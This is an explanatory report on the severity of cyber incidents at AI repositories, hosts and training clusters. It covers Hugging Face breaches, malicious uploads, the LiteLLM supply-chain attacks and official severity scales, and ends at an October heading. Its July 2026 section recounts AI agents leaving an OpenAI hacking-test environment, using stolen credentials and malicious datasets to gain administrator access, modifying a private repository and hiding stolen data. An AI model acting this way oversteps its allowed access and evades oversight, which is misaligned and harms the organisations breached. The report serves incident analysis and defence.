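# Cyber incidents at AI repositories, hosts and training clusters: how severe they are and whether one could be catastrophic

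## What AI infrastructure is and how the harm of an incident is measured

AI infrastructure is the set of repositories, hosting services, shared software and computing clusters that people use to build, store, distribute and run AI models. Few organisations that use AI own all of it. A bank that adds a chatbot to its website usually rents the model from one company and connects to it with free software from another supplier, and both may serve thousands of other customers. An intruder who gets into one supplier can therefore reach many organisations at once. Between 2024 and October 2026, incidents affected all four kinds of infrastructure: the model repository Hugging Face, the software package LiteLLM, the hosting company Fireworks AI, and training clusters, including one at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. Any assessment of how severe such incidents are, and whether one could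 be catastrophic, depends partly on facts that victims are slow to publish and partly on what counts as harm.

### One model's route to its users

Companies train language models on training clusters, which are large groups of linked processors that run for weeks or months. A program feeds the processors text and keeps adjusting billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model's output improves. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on the most advanced models, describes a weight as a parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the online archive AGORA). For practical purposes the weights are the model, so anyone who copies the file and has enough hardware can run it without the developer's filters or knowledge.

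An intruder inside the cluster could copy the weights or the research code, or tamper with the training data to give the finished model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers. They could also ruin the training run, or use the processors for something else, such as mining cryptocurrency, while the owner pays for the electricity. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank what the field should do about AI security. A national policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets ranked first in importance, and two separate hardware protections for model weights were also in the top ten.

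If the developer wants others to use the weights freely, it uploads them to a model repository, a site such as Hugging Face where people share models, datasets and small applications. The applications run on the site's machines and often hold their makers' credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that give a person or program access to other systems. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face and two similar platforms, Replicate and ModelScope. The scan found backdoors in 27 of them, or about one in 36,000, though a scan with preset rules will miss some. A few had been there for over a year, and some had spread because the platforms let users duplicate each other's applications. An intruder who controlled the repository itself could steal private models and users' credentials, replace a popular model with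 a tampered one, or halt downloads, which would stop any product that downloads its model each time it starts.

Large models need more hardware than most businesses own, so a model usually goes next to an inference host, a company that runs models on its own or rented machines and sells access to them. (A developer that keeps its weights private skips the repository and hosts the model itself or through a large cloud company.) Every question and answer passes through the host's machines. An intruder there could read customers' prompts, copy the private models that customers have stored, alter the answers, or cut off every application that depends on the service. Gu and colleagues recount that Replicate once mistakenly put several customers' applications on a shared network, which made it possible to steal private models and manipulate answers. In their own tests, they found no such gap in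 the isolation between applications on the three platforms, but they did find that different users of the *same* application could end up sharing its logs and running environment.

The last part is the application that the user sees. Its programmer usually installs a ready-made package instead of writing the code that talks to the host, and that package runs with the same access as the application, including its credentials. Someone who slips malicious code into a new release of the package gets into every machine that installs it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or a supplier they already trust. Ordinary flaws spread the same way, and 139,475 of the applications in the scan were running outdated toolkits with publicly known flaws that could let an outsider run code on them. Someone who steals a customer's key can also use or resell access to paid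 models while the customer is billed, which is known as LLMjacking.

The harm from an intrusion often occurs in a different system from the one the intruder first entered. A malicious package can expose the key to an inference host, and a key stolen from a repository can give access to a training cluster, so which company was breached is a poor guide to how serious the breach was.

### Secrecy, tampering and outage

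US federal law defines an incident as anything that, without lawful authority, jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system. This means that somebody reads what should be secret, somebody changes what should not be changed, or something stops working. The definition appears in the *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, the rules for reporting incidents to CISA, the US government's civilian cyber security agency.

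Customers notice an outage within minutes, and most of the damage stops when service returns. A theft of secrets may escape notice altogether, because the owner still has the original. Tampering is a particular problem for AI infrastructure because the damage from a doctored model or package comes later, on the machines of people who had no part in the original intrusion and may never hear of it. One break-in can cause all three kinds of harm. If an intruder stole a host's keys, used them to edit a model and then wiped the servers, people would notice only the outage that day.

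### Five measures of severity

Reach is the number of people, organisations and machines that an incident affected. CISA has federal agencies count affected systems, records and users separately. This is sensible because the counts can differ widely. For example, a single stolen administrator's key may expose a million users' records.

Sensitivity concerns what the intruder accessed. CISA's list distinguishes personal data, proprietary information such as trade secrets, data about a critical system, and the core credentials that give access to everything else. Model weights would presumably count as proprietary information, like any other trade secret. That rating seems too low for the weights of a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability available) if a thief could use the model to hurt people.

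Time undetected is the time from an intruder's entry until somebody notices. It limits what an investigator can rule out. CISA's required fields include when the activity was first detected but not when it began, and many companies also publish only the date of discovery.

Recoverability is how far the victim can undo the damage. CISA divides it into four classes. Recovery is "regular" if its time is predictable with existing resources, "supplemented" if it is predictable with extra resources, and "extended" if it is unpredictable and needs outside help. The worst class is "not recoverable", and CISA's example is sensitive data that someone has posted publicly. A host can replace stolen keys in an afternoon, but stolen weights belong in the worst class as soon as a copy leaves the victim's systems, even if it is never posted, because nobody can retrieve the copy.

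Measured loss is the money lost in an incident, counted by a stated method, and the figure depends heavily on which costs the method includes. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit set up by the insurance industry, counts costs such as business interruption, incident response and extortion payments, but leaves out regulatory fines and apology payments, according to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). It also leaves out longer-term losses, such as those from litigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks*. By that method, a theft of model weights might show almost no loss, since the owner would lose sales to a competitor over years. Many incidents at AI companies have no published loss figure, but they may still have caused losses.

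All five measures can mislead if they count access as harm. The scan by Gu and colleagues flagged 936 applications that appeared to leak credentials into publicly readable logs, even though their makers had followed the platform's official guidance for storing credentials. The team checked a sample by hand and found that many of the leaks were real, but the scan cannot show whether anyone read or used the credentials. The 27 backdoors are firmer evidence of wrongdoing because somebody had to put them there, but they do not show how many visitors were harmed.

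Victims' statements about tampering need similar care. A company that reports "no evidence of tampering" has looked, with more or less effort, and found nothing. An honest platform could have said the same about those backdoored applications during the year when nobody had noticed them. To show that nobody tampered, a company needs either complete logs that the intruder could not edit or a digital fingerprint of the weights file that was computed before the break-in and kept out of the intruder's reach. A matching fingerprint is nearly conclusive for a finished file, but it is much weaker evidence for a model that was still in training while the intruder was inside, because there is no clean original.

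### What official scales count as severe

SB 53 puts numbers on catastrophe. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. Size alone is not enough. The model must also be doing one of three things:

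- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property.

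The act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk and any loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Unauthorised access to the weights, or their alteration or theft, qualifies only if death or bodily injury results. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's best model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell California under that heading. The act's whistleblower chapter has wider wording that includes damage to property, but uses it to determine which employees are protected.

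Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of financial loss, so a single death qualifies.

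The Cyber Monitoring Centre's scale, by contrast, measures severity almost entirely by financial loss. It runs from 1 to 5 and combines the total loss with the number of organisations that lost at least £1,000 in their UK operations. Category 5 means a total loss above £5 billion and, on IT Brew's reading of the Centre's grid, more than 136,000 organisations. Losses of £1 billion to £5 billion correspond to Category 3, which includes the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, according to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025). Sources disagree about Category 1, which Computer Weekly puts below £100 million and SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre* starts at £100 million. SCL's version fits better with the Centre's threshold for taking up a case, which CIR Magazine's *CMC launches first ever cyber event severity scale* gives as a potential impact above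 £100 million on more than one organisation.

Under the US national scoring system, CISA's analysts grade eight attributes of an incident, including its effect on services, the information lost, recoverability, who did it, and how far other sectors depend on the victim. A weighted average of the grades gives a score from 0 to 100, according to the Cyber Policy Portal, and the score maps to a priority level. None of the levels has a dollar threshold. A "High" incident is likely to have a demonstrable impact on public health or safety, national or economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence, and a "Severe" incident is likely to have a significant impact on them. "Emergency" requires an imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives.

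### A $2 billion outage on each scale

In a hypothetical incident, an attack takes a large inference host offline for several days. Thousands of businesses lose sales and pay for emergency repairs, at a total cost of $2 billion (roughly £1.5 billion, at $1.33 to the pound). Nobody is hurt, and no model weights or data are leaked.

| Scale | Likely class | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Outside the definition if people did it with ordinary tools; possibly inside if a frontier model attacked without meaningful human oversight | The cause, and whether lost business is "loss of property" |
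| EU AI Act | Doubtful | Whether an AI system's own incident or malfunction led to the harm, and whether the harm was to property or was an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Cyber Monitoring Centre | About Category 3 if the whole loss fell in the UK; near the bottom of the scale if a tenth did | Where the victims are, and how many |
| US scoring system | High or Severe | Which services went down with the host |

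The US entry is a judgment based on the wording of the levels. Nobody outside the agency can compute the score, because the official calculator, US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, uses notional settings that differ from the real ones. The British entry could change too. Computer Weekly reports that the Centre plans a US operation, which would presumably count American losses.

California's entry is unusual because two outages with the same victims and the same financial losses can fall on opposite sides of the line, depending on whether a person or a model caused them. That distinction suits a statute that regulates model developers better than it suits a measure of damage. Without those conditions, a workable lower threshold for a catastrophic incident is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, regardless of the cause. If business losses count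 as damage, the imaginary outage passes this threshold. So does the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, at an estimated £1.9 billion, though few people would call a carmaker's lost production a catastrophe in the everyday sense. The dollar threshold is low, and an incident that barely passes it is far less severe than one that causes mass death.

### What goes unreported

Under SB 53, frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a frontier model, must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Repositories, inference hosts and volunteers who maintain software packages have no such duty unless they also train frontier models. Developers must report within 15 days of discovering an incident, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Members of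 the public can also report incidents through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The reports are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will see only an anonymised, aggregated annual summary, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027.

In Europe, similarly, providers of high-risk AI systems report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities and not to the public (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*). In the United States, federal civilian agencies must notify CISA within one hour of identifying an incident and must tell Congress about major ones within seven days. For everyone else, the 2017 guidelines make reporting voluntary. Congress voted in 2022 to make it compulsory for much of the country's critical infrastructure and left the details to CISA, so the guidelines are at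 best a partial guide to what a company must report today.

Duties to notify regulators can also be stricter for data leaks than for outages. Ciaran Martin, who chairs the Cyber Monitoring Centre's technical committee, gave Computer Weekly the example of the Irish health service, which a criminal group disrupted for months in 2021. Cancer surgery stopped, but the service had to notify regulators only after the attackers released medical data. Similarly, an AI host may have to explain less to regulators about a week-long outage than about a leaked list of email addresses.

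Firms registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 9,001 AI incidents since 2016 with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to sort both into 24 types of risk, and a human coder checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filings from both before and after the incident. In half of these, the company had never disclosed that type of risk. Merging the types into seven broad groups only lowered this share to 42%. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

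The study's figure for system failures, a group that includes attacks on AI systems, looks better, with filings covering the risk type in 67% of cases. This is a generous measure, because a filing counted if it named that type of risk, and almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Earlier research on ordinary cyber security, which the paper cites, found that companies' warnings became less informative about later breaches after official guidance in 2011 led them to issue warnings regardless of their exposure. Privately held hosts and volunteer projects do not make these filings.

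Public incident databases miss cases for a different reason. They collect events in which an AI system led to harm, directly or indirectly, and the largest of the three that the study used builds its list by clustering news reports. An intruder who copies model weights from a cluster harms an AI company, but no AI system causes the harm, so the theft may not meet the definition even if a journalist hears of it. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and they are skewed towards incidents that a victim chose to announce, a customer could see or an outside researcher happened to find. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of threat information and incident reports second in importance. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security testing. They disclose that some of the recommendations could enlarge its market, but they do not name incident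 sharing as one of these.

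## Intrusions and malicious uploads at Hugging Face, 2024 to 2026

A repository such as Hugging Face has to open files that strangers upload. Its machines read datasets so that visitors can preview and search them, and some datasets include code that the machines run to load them. Hugging Face also hosts applications, called Spaces, that consist entirely of strangers' code. A plain file-storage service can leave uploads unopened, but a repository that did so would lose much of what people use it for.

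Gu and colleagues, whose scan found the 27 backdoored applications, also compared how much freedom platforms give uploaders. ModelScope requires them to build on software it has prepared, while Hugging Face lets them build on anything, including malicious software. Both platforms and Replicate allow an application to contact any address on the internet, so a malicious one can send whatever its visitors type to an outside server. The team also describes a flaw in Hugging Face's official model-conversion application that let attackers impersonate the site's conversion bot and manipulate other people's applications.

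### The 2024 theft of secrets

In 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to its platform that had compromised the secrets of multiple users, according to Gu and colleagues. A secret is a credential that an application's maker has stored with the site. The company whose system the credential opens may not know that its customer stored it on Hugging Face.

The paper doesn't say how many secrets were taken in 2024. Its scan found that 132,853 public applications on the site relied on 253,755 stored secrets, which indicates how much a thorough thief could take now. Some will be worthless test keys. Even so, a break-in that reached all of them could lead to many thousands of break-ins elsewhere, and no single victim would see the full extent of the attack.

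### Fake and malicious uploads

An attacker can also do harm without breaking in, because anyone can open an account. In May 2026 somebody uploaded a repository that posed as an OpenAI release called "Privacy Filter". It reached the top of the site's trending list and delivered a program that steals passwords, according to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending, Delivered Rust Infostealer* (2026). CipherWatch advised anyone who had run the repository's loading script to assume that every credential on the computer had been stolen. The passwords it listed for changing included those for npm, PyPI and Docker Hub, which programmers use to publish software. These are the most worrying, because a thief with a programmer's publishing account can mount a supply-chain attack.

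CipherWatch points out that Hugging Face users can pick any display name and that developers place a lot of trust in repositories that seem to come from a famous AI company. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* says mobile app stores invested heavily in reviewing submissions, whereas AI repositories are weaker here because they grew out of academic publishing, which valued easy sharing.

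CipherWatch's headline figure of 244,000 affected users deserves little weight. If it comes from a download counter, as such figures usually do, it includes repeat and automated downloads, and the attackers could have inflated it to climb the trending list. Only people who ran the script were at risk. The true number of victims could be a small fraction of 244,000, though the top of the trending list on such a popular site exposes a malicious upload to many potential victims.

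### What the scan of 972,546 applications found

Between September 2024 and December 2025, Gu and colleagues collected the code, software images and descriptions of public applications for a scan, including 938,602 applications from Hugging Face. When preset rules could not settle a case, a program traced data through the code to check whether a visitor's input could reach a function that runs commands, or whether a stored secret could end up in a log.

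The team checked samples of the program's findings by hand and confirmed only a minority of them. The program flagged 1,442 places where a visitor might be able to run commands on the application's machine, and the team confirmed 83 of the 300 it examined. The program also flagged 936 applications as possibly leaking secrets into readable logs, and the team confirmed 94 of the 500 it examined. If the samples are typical, about 400 of the flagged places are dangerous and about 175 of the flagged applications leak secrets. Many of the false alarms on secrets came from applications that printed only part of a key, such as its first five characters.

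Publicly exposed credentials were more common. The scan found 3,418 distinct keys and tokens written directly into the code or software images of 4,846 applications, where anybody could copy them, though some will have expired. An official Replicate application contained a token for the Replicate team's own Hugging Face account, which also appeared in the images of 76 other applications. The researchers also found 65 applications protected by passwords that were readable in their own code. One was a course-recommendation system at Wichita State University, built on real student data, whose published code contained the password to its administration panel.

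Visitors also leaked data, usually without knowing it. The program identified 9,372 applications that logged their users' input, most often prompts. In 62 of these applications, the input included personal medical information.

Deliberate wrongdoing was rarer. The scan found hidden cryptocurrency mining in 43 applications, 42 of them on Hugging Face. The other, on Replicate, offered to enlarge images and mined on expensive processors that the visitor paid for. The team lists some of the 27 backdoors as suspicious rather than confirmed. Even if all 70 applications were malicious, they would make up less than one in 10,000 of those scanned. A visitor who picks an application at random is therefore fairly safe, but attackers don't rely on random visitors. The fake OpenAI repository got its audience through a famous name and the site's own ranking.

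The scan covered only public applications, so it says nothing about those that companies keep private.

### July 2026, day by day

In July 2026 a group of AI agents got past the public part of Hugging Face's site and into its production systems. The agents had left an environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and no person was directing their steps.

**9 and 10 July (Thursday and Friday).** The earliest action Hugging Face recovered was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, according to the company's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents worked from outside for two days. On 10 July, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the site, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The scan had been counting leaks of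 this kind since 2024.

On Saturday 11 July, an agent published a dataset that caused a production worker, one of the machines that process uploads, to expose its own files, including credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems. Later that day the agents began running commands on workers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the entry to two flaws in how the system handled datasets, both since closed. By about midnight the agents had administrator-level access to a connected cluster. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions took place that Saturday.

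**12 July (Sunday).** The agents read production secrets and private data. They also started a program with high privileges in another cluster, which requires more than read-only access. They used a stolen key to the company's private network to reach 181 enrolled devices, according to noze. The agents went from their first command on a single worker to high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours, according to OpenAI.

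On **Monday 13 July**, an agent modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and opened a draft proposal to merge the change. Hugging Face's security team cut off the intruder's network access the same day, and the last recovered action came at 14:14 UTC.

On **16 July**, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and said that it had told law enforcement. By then it knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

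**21 July.** OpenAI publicly admitted that its models were responsible. The day before, its investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI (2026) said all the evidence suggested the models were narrowly focused on getting the test solutions. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

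The Record noted at the time that the two companies gave different accounts of how the agents got in. OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. Later accounts largely resolve the conflict, because the agents used both. Hugging Face published its full reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. A day later, OpenAI added that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the remaining two.

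### What the agents reached, and what they left alone

OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's summary together give this inventory:

- 41 production workers on which the agents ran commands, with full control of at least one underlying machine;
- administrator-level access to one connected cluster;
- four private code repositories, which the agents downloaded;
- credentials for Hugging Face's private network, several cloud environments, its code repositories and its internal messaging platform;
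- five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest that they held the challenges and solutions of the test or of a related one.

The two companies' accounts differ in some details. noze, working from the reconstruction of 27 July, describes administrator access to several internal clusters and blames a configuration mistake that gave a shared service account the highest level of rights. The reported number of datasets has also changed. A day after the reconstruction appeared, Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) still gave an earlier count of three partial datasets. OpenAI also lists ten protected rows from a model-evaluation dataset, which may or may not be one of the five. These differences do not change the general picture that the agents had wide access and took very little customer content.

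Hugging Face says that the intrusion affected no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages. The evidence is strongest for the packages. According to noze, the company compared its published packages and software images with their expected digital fingerprints, and they matched. For models, datasets and Spaces, Hugging Face said in its first disclosure only that it had found "no evidence of tampering". It later said more firmly that the intrusion had not affected them, after reconstructing the agents' actions from its own logs and from logs it recovered from a machine that the agents had used as a base. Two sets of logs are better evidence than one, but the conclusion still depends on how complete both were.

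The agents put stolen files in public repositories on Hugging Face itself, where anyone watching could have collected them. A security vendor's automated monitoring catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510, including stolen files with their contents largely intact, according to the vendor's account in *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media. The two repositories the vendor collected from covered under nine hours of a campaign that lasted more than four days.

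### Small damage and dangerous access

On one reading, this was a minor incident with an alarming cause. The customer content the agents took was a set of answers to a hacking test, which are of little use to anyone not taking the test. The agents read an internal database but did not write to it, and network records rule out bulk extraction from it, according to noze. Most of the 17,600 actions failed. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the reconstruction, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it set an option that makes the service simulate the action instead of performing it.

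Most of this evidence comes from Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, the company responsible. OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers check its understanding of what the models had done in Hugging Face's network. This is a real check, although OpenAI chose and paid the reviewers. In late July, noze still listed independent forensic confirmation as an open question. Neither company had an obvious motive to invent a small theft of test answers, but both would prefer the incident to look small.

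The other reading is based on what the agents could have done. Public reports indicate that they had several kinds of write access. A compromised service account gave them permission to change Hugging Face's source code, and they used it to modify a private repository. They could also start programs in a cluster. The 14 exposed user accounts had write access to the site. The agents had also obtained a key Hugging Face uses to sign identity tokens, so they could make valid tokens. An agent used one of these to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account.

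According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes, but OpenAI describes an agent modifying a private repository on a branch and triggering the automated checks that run on new code. Somebody then closed the proposed change and deleted the branch, and nothing from it reached a release. Both accounts can be true if the review described only what remained at the end. As *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out, the absence of an unauthorised package does not mean that nobody had write access.

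How much worse the intrusion could have been depends on what the intruder wanted. There is a strong case that a thief could have done more harm, since a spy with the signing key, the cloud credentials and a place on the private network could have looked for unreleased models and customers' secrets instead of the test answers these agents looked for. The case for disruption is nearly as strong, because an intruder with administrator rights could at least have shut down the parts of the service that those clusters ran. The case is weaker for quietly replacing a popular model, which is one way a repository breach might cause mass harm. The agents are not known to have written to another organisation's public model. The signing key might have made that possible, but its documented use was a download. A poisoned change to Hugging Face's own software would also have had to be merged and released,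 and any requirement for a second person's approval would have made that harder.

A hostile intruder probably would not have been caught as quickly. These agents made thousands of failed attempts, which left traces, and a patient human thief who wanted only the signing key would have left far fewer. So the best explanation for the small amount of damage is what the agents were looking for. Hugging Face's defences ended the intrusion on the third day, but by then the agents had held dangerous access for more than a day.

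### A new owner

On 3 September, seven weeks after the disclosure, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*. Nvidia is the dominant maker of the processors used to train and run AI models. After the purchase, it would also own the best-known source of the open models that mostly run on its hardware.

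Nvidia can afford round-the-clock monitoring more easily than a smaller company can. It had also responded to the incident by launching an alliance for open security tools on 27 July, arguing that defenders need AI models they can run themselves, Help Net Security reported. But if the two companies come to share staff accounts, networks or build systems, one stolen credential could threaten both the repository and the software that drives Nvidia's processors. The sale does not create that link by itself. It would depend on decisions about internal access that outsiders rarely see.

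### The five measures

| | Theft of secrets, 2024 | Fake OpenAI repository, May 2026 | Intrusion, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Multiple users | Unknown; one unchecked count gives 244,000 | 41 workers, several clusters, five customer datasets, four accounts elsewhere |
| Sensitivity | Keys to outside services | Every credential on a victim's computer | Core credentials, private code, test answers |
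| Time undetected | Unknown | Unknown | At most about two and a half days inside |
| Recoverability | Good for the keys, poor for anything read with them | Left to each victim | Good for the systems, poor for the copied files |
| Measured loss | None known | None known | None in either company's first statement |

In the July incident, the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). That is short, but part of the delay in stopping them was avoidable. Several security tools raised signals during the attack, and nobody combined them or gave them enough priority, according to noze. Hugging Face says that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that alerts used to take longer to reach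 responders at weekends.

Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the stolen credentials, began replacing others as a precaution and advised users to change their access tokens. This part of the recovery went well, but identifying which credentials the agents had taken was harder because they had scrambled their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after working out the scrambling scheme. If they had stopped at the first search, most of the stolen keys could have kept working. Safety filters on commercial AI models blocked much of this analysis because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face had to run an openly available Chinese model on its own machines.

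The copied files, however, belong in CISA's worst class, "not recoverable", because the agents put some of what they stole in public repositories. Leaked test answers can't be made secret again, and the private source code may help a later intruder find flaws.

The obvious financial costs are staff time, outside investigators and rebuilding machines. The public accounts contain no reports of a long outage or injuries, and no evidence of a loss near $1 billion.

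## Malicious releases of the LiteLLM package, March and October 2026

LiteLLM is a free software package that connects an application to AI models from many companies. It translates between the companies' different formats for requests and answers, so a programmer can switch models without rewriting the application. The company that maintains the package, also called LiteLLM, advertises access to more than 100 models. *Three's a Crowd* (2026), by the security firm Wiz, reports that the package is present in 36% of the cloud environments in Wiz's data, though Wiz's customers may use more AI software than most companies do.

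Companies can also run LiteLLM as a gateway, a central server that passes requests from their staff and applications to AI providers. The gateway needs a working key for each provider to log in for them, and it may run on machines that also hold passwords for databases and cloud accounts. Someone who gets malicious code into LiteLLM can collect all of these without breaking into any provider, as the security firm Sonatype's researchers pointed out in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026).

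Ordinary bugs can expose the same keys. In some configurations, one bug could cause the gateway to copy keys into its usage logs in readable form. LiteLLM (2026) dates it to 18 March, six days before the first attack.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March attack began with Trivy, Aqua Security's free tool for scanning software for known flaws. Companies run it inside their build systems, which automatically test and package software, and it can often read the credentials there.

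In late February, somebody stole one of the Trivy project's access tokens, according to Trend Micro (2026). Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days, during which some of the old ones still worked. Aqua later said the intruder could have used a token that still worked to copy the replacements, Help Net Security reported. On 19 March, the criminal group TeamPCP used working credentials to plant a credential stealer in 76 of the 77 published versions of a component that runs Trivy on the code-hosting site GitHub. LWN describes Trivy as a stepping stone to other projects.

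LiteLLM was one of those projects. *Security Townhall Updates*, by its chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes three weaknesses in LiteLLM's build system. The system didn't specify a fixed version of Trivy, ran all its steps in one shared environment, and permanently kept the credentials for publishing LiteLLM in that environment. Dholakia and Jaff believe the attackers got those credentials through the compromised scanner.

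On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious releases directly to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which programmers install Python packages. The source code on GitHub did not contain the malicious code, so anyone who inspected it would have seen nothing wrong.

The malware searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, private login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. In the first release, it ran only if a program loaded the gateway. In the second, installing the package was enough to run it, according to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that customers who used its cloud service or its official Docker image, a ready-to-run bundle of the software, were not affected. The image specified exact versions of its components, so it did not install the malicious releases.

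Callum McMahon, a research scientist at the company FutureSearch, was the first to warn about the releases. He noticed the malware only because a bug made it launch more and more copies of itself until it overloaded his computer. Without that bug, the releases could have stayed up for much longer. After his warning, bot accounts flooded the GitHub discussion of the attack. According to an analysis that FutureSearch cites, 76% of these accounts were also part of a network that had earlier tried to suppress warnings about Trivy.

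### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM says the malicious releases were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, and FutureSearch counts 46 minutes until PyPI blocked further installs at 11:25. However, PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which puts the upload just before 09:00, counting back from 11:25. Wiz also puts the start earlier, at about 08:30. PyPI's figure deserves the most weight because PyPI runs the site and keeps the logs.

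The download counts also fit the longer period. FutureSearch found 46,996 downloads of the two releases in its 46-minute period, while PyPI found more than 119,000 in total. So roughly 72,000 downloads may have happened before the period that LiteLLM told its users to check. A company that installed the package at 09:30 could have read the notice and wrongly concluded that it was safe, unless it also checked the package's version number.

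Some victims may not have known that they used LiteLLM. FutureSearch found 2,337 other packages on PyPI that depend on it, and 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases. Anyone who installed one of those packages while the malicious releases were available could have received the malware with it.

### The 2,488 domains in the stolen archive

In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of material stolen in the March attack. It linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. Another firm, CloudSEK, said close to 2,500 organisations were exposed.

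That figure counts names, and a company's name can get into such an archive in several ways. The malware may have run on the company's own machines, a contractor's computer may have held a login to one of its systems, or a stolen settings file may have mentioned its service. The last explanation is especially plausible for AWS and Salesforce, since so many other businesses use them. Ofonagoro (2026) is more careful in the summary of *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* than in the headline, writing only that the releases "may have" exposed those credentials.

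Counting a company as harmed requires evidence that the malware took something important or that somebody used a stolen credential. Such evidence exists for LiteLLM itself, which lost its publishing credentials through Trivy. The communications company Telnyx is another documented victim of the campaign. On 27 March, attackers published malicious releases of its package, and those releases stayed on PyPI for 3 hours 42 minutes. PyPI traces the Telnyx and LiteLLM attacks to the same Trivy compromise, so Telnyx was not necessarily a victim of LiteLLM's malicious releases.

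Companies whose credentials are in the archive also face a threat from ransomware. The ransomware group Vect later announced a partnership with TeamPCP, and Akamai (2026) says this significantly raised the danger to any organisation whose credentials the attackers already had. The archive can't show which companies changed their credentials in time.

### The October attack by date

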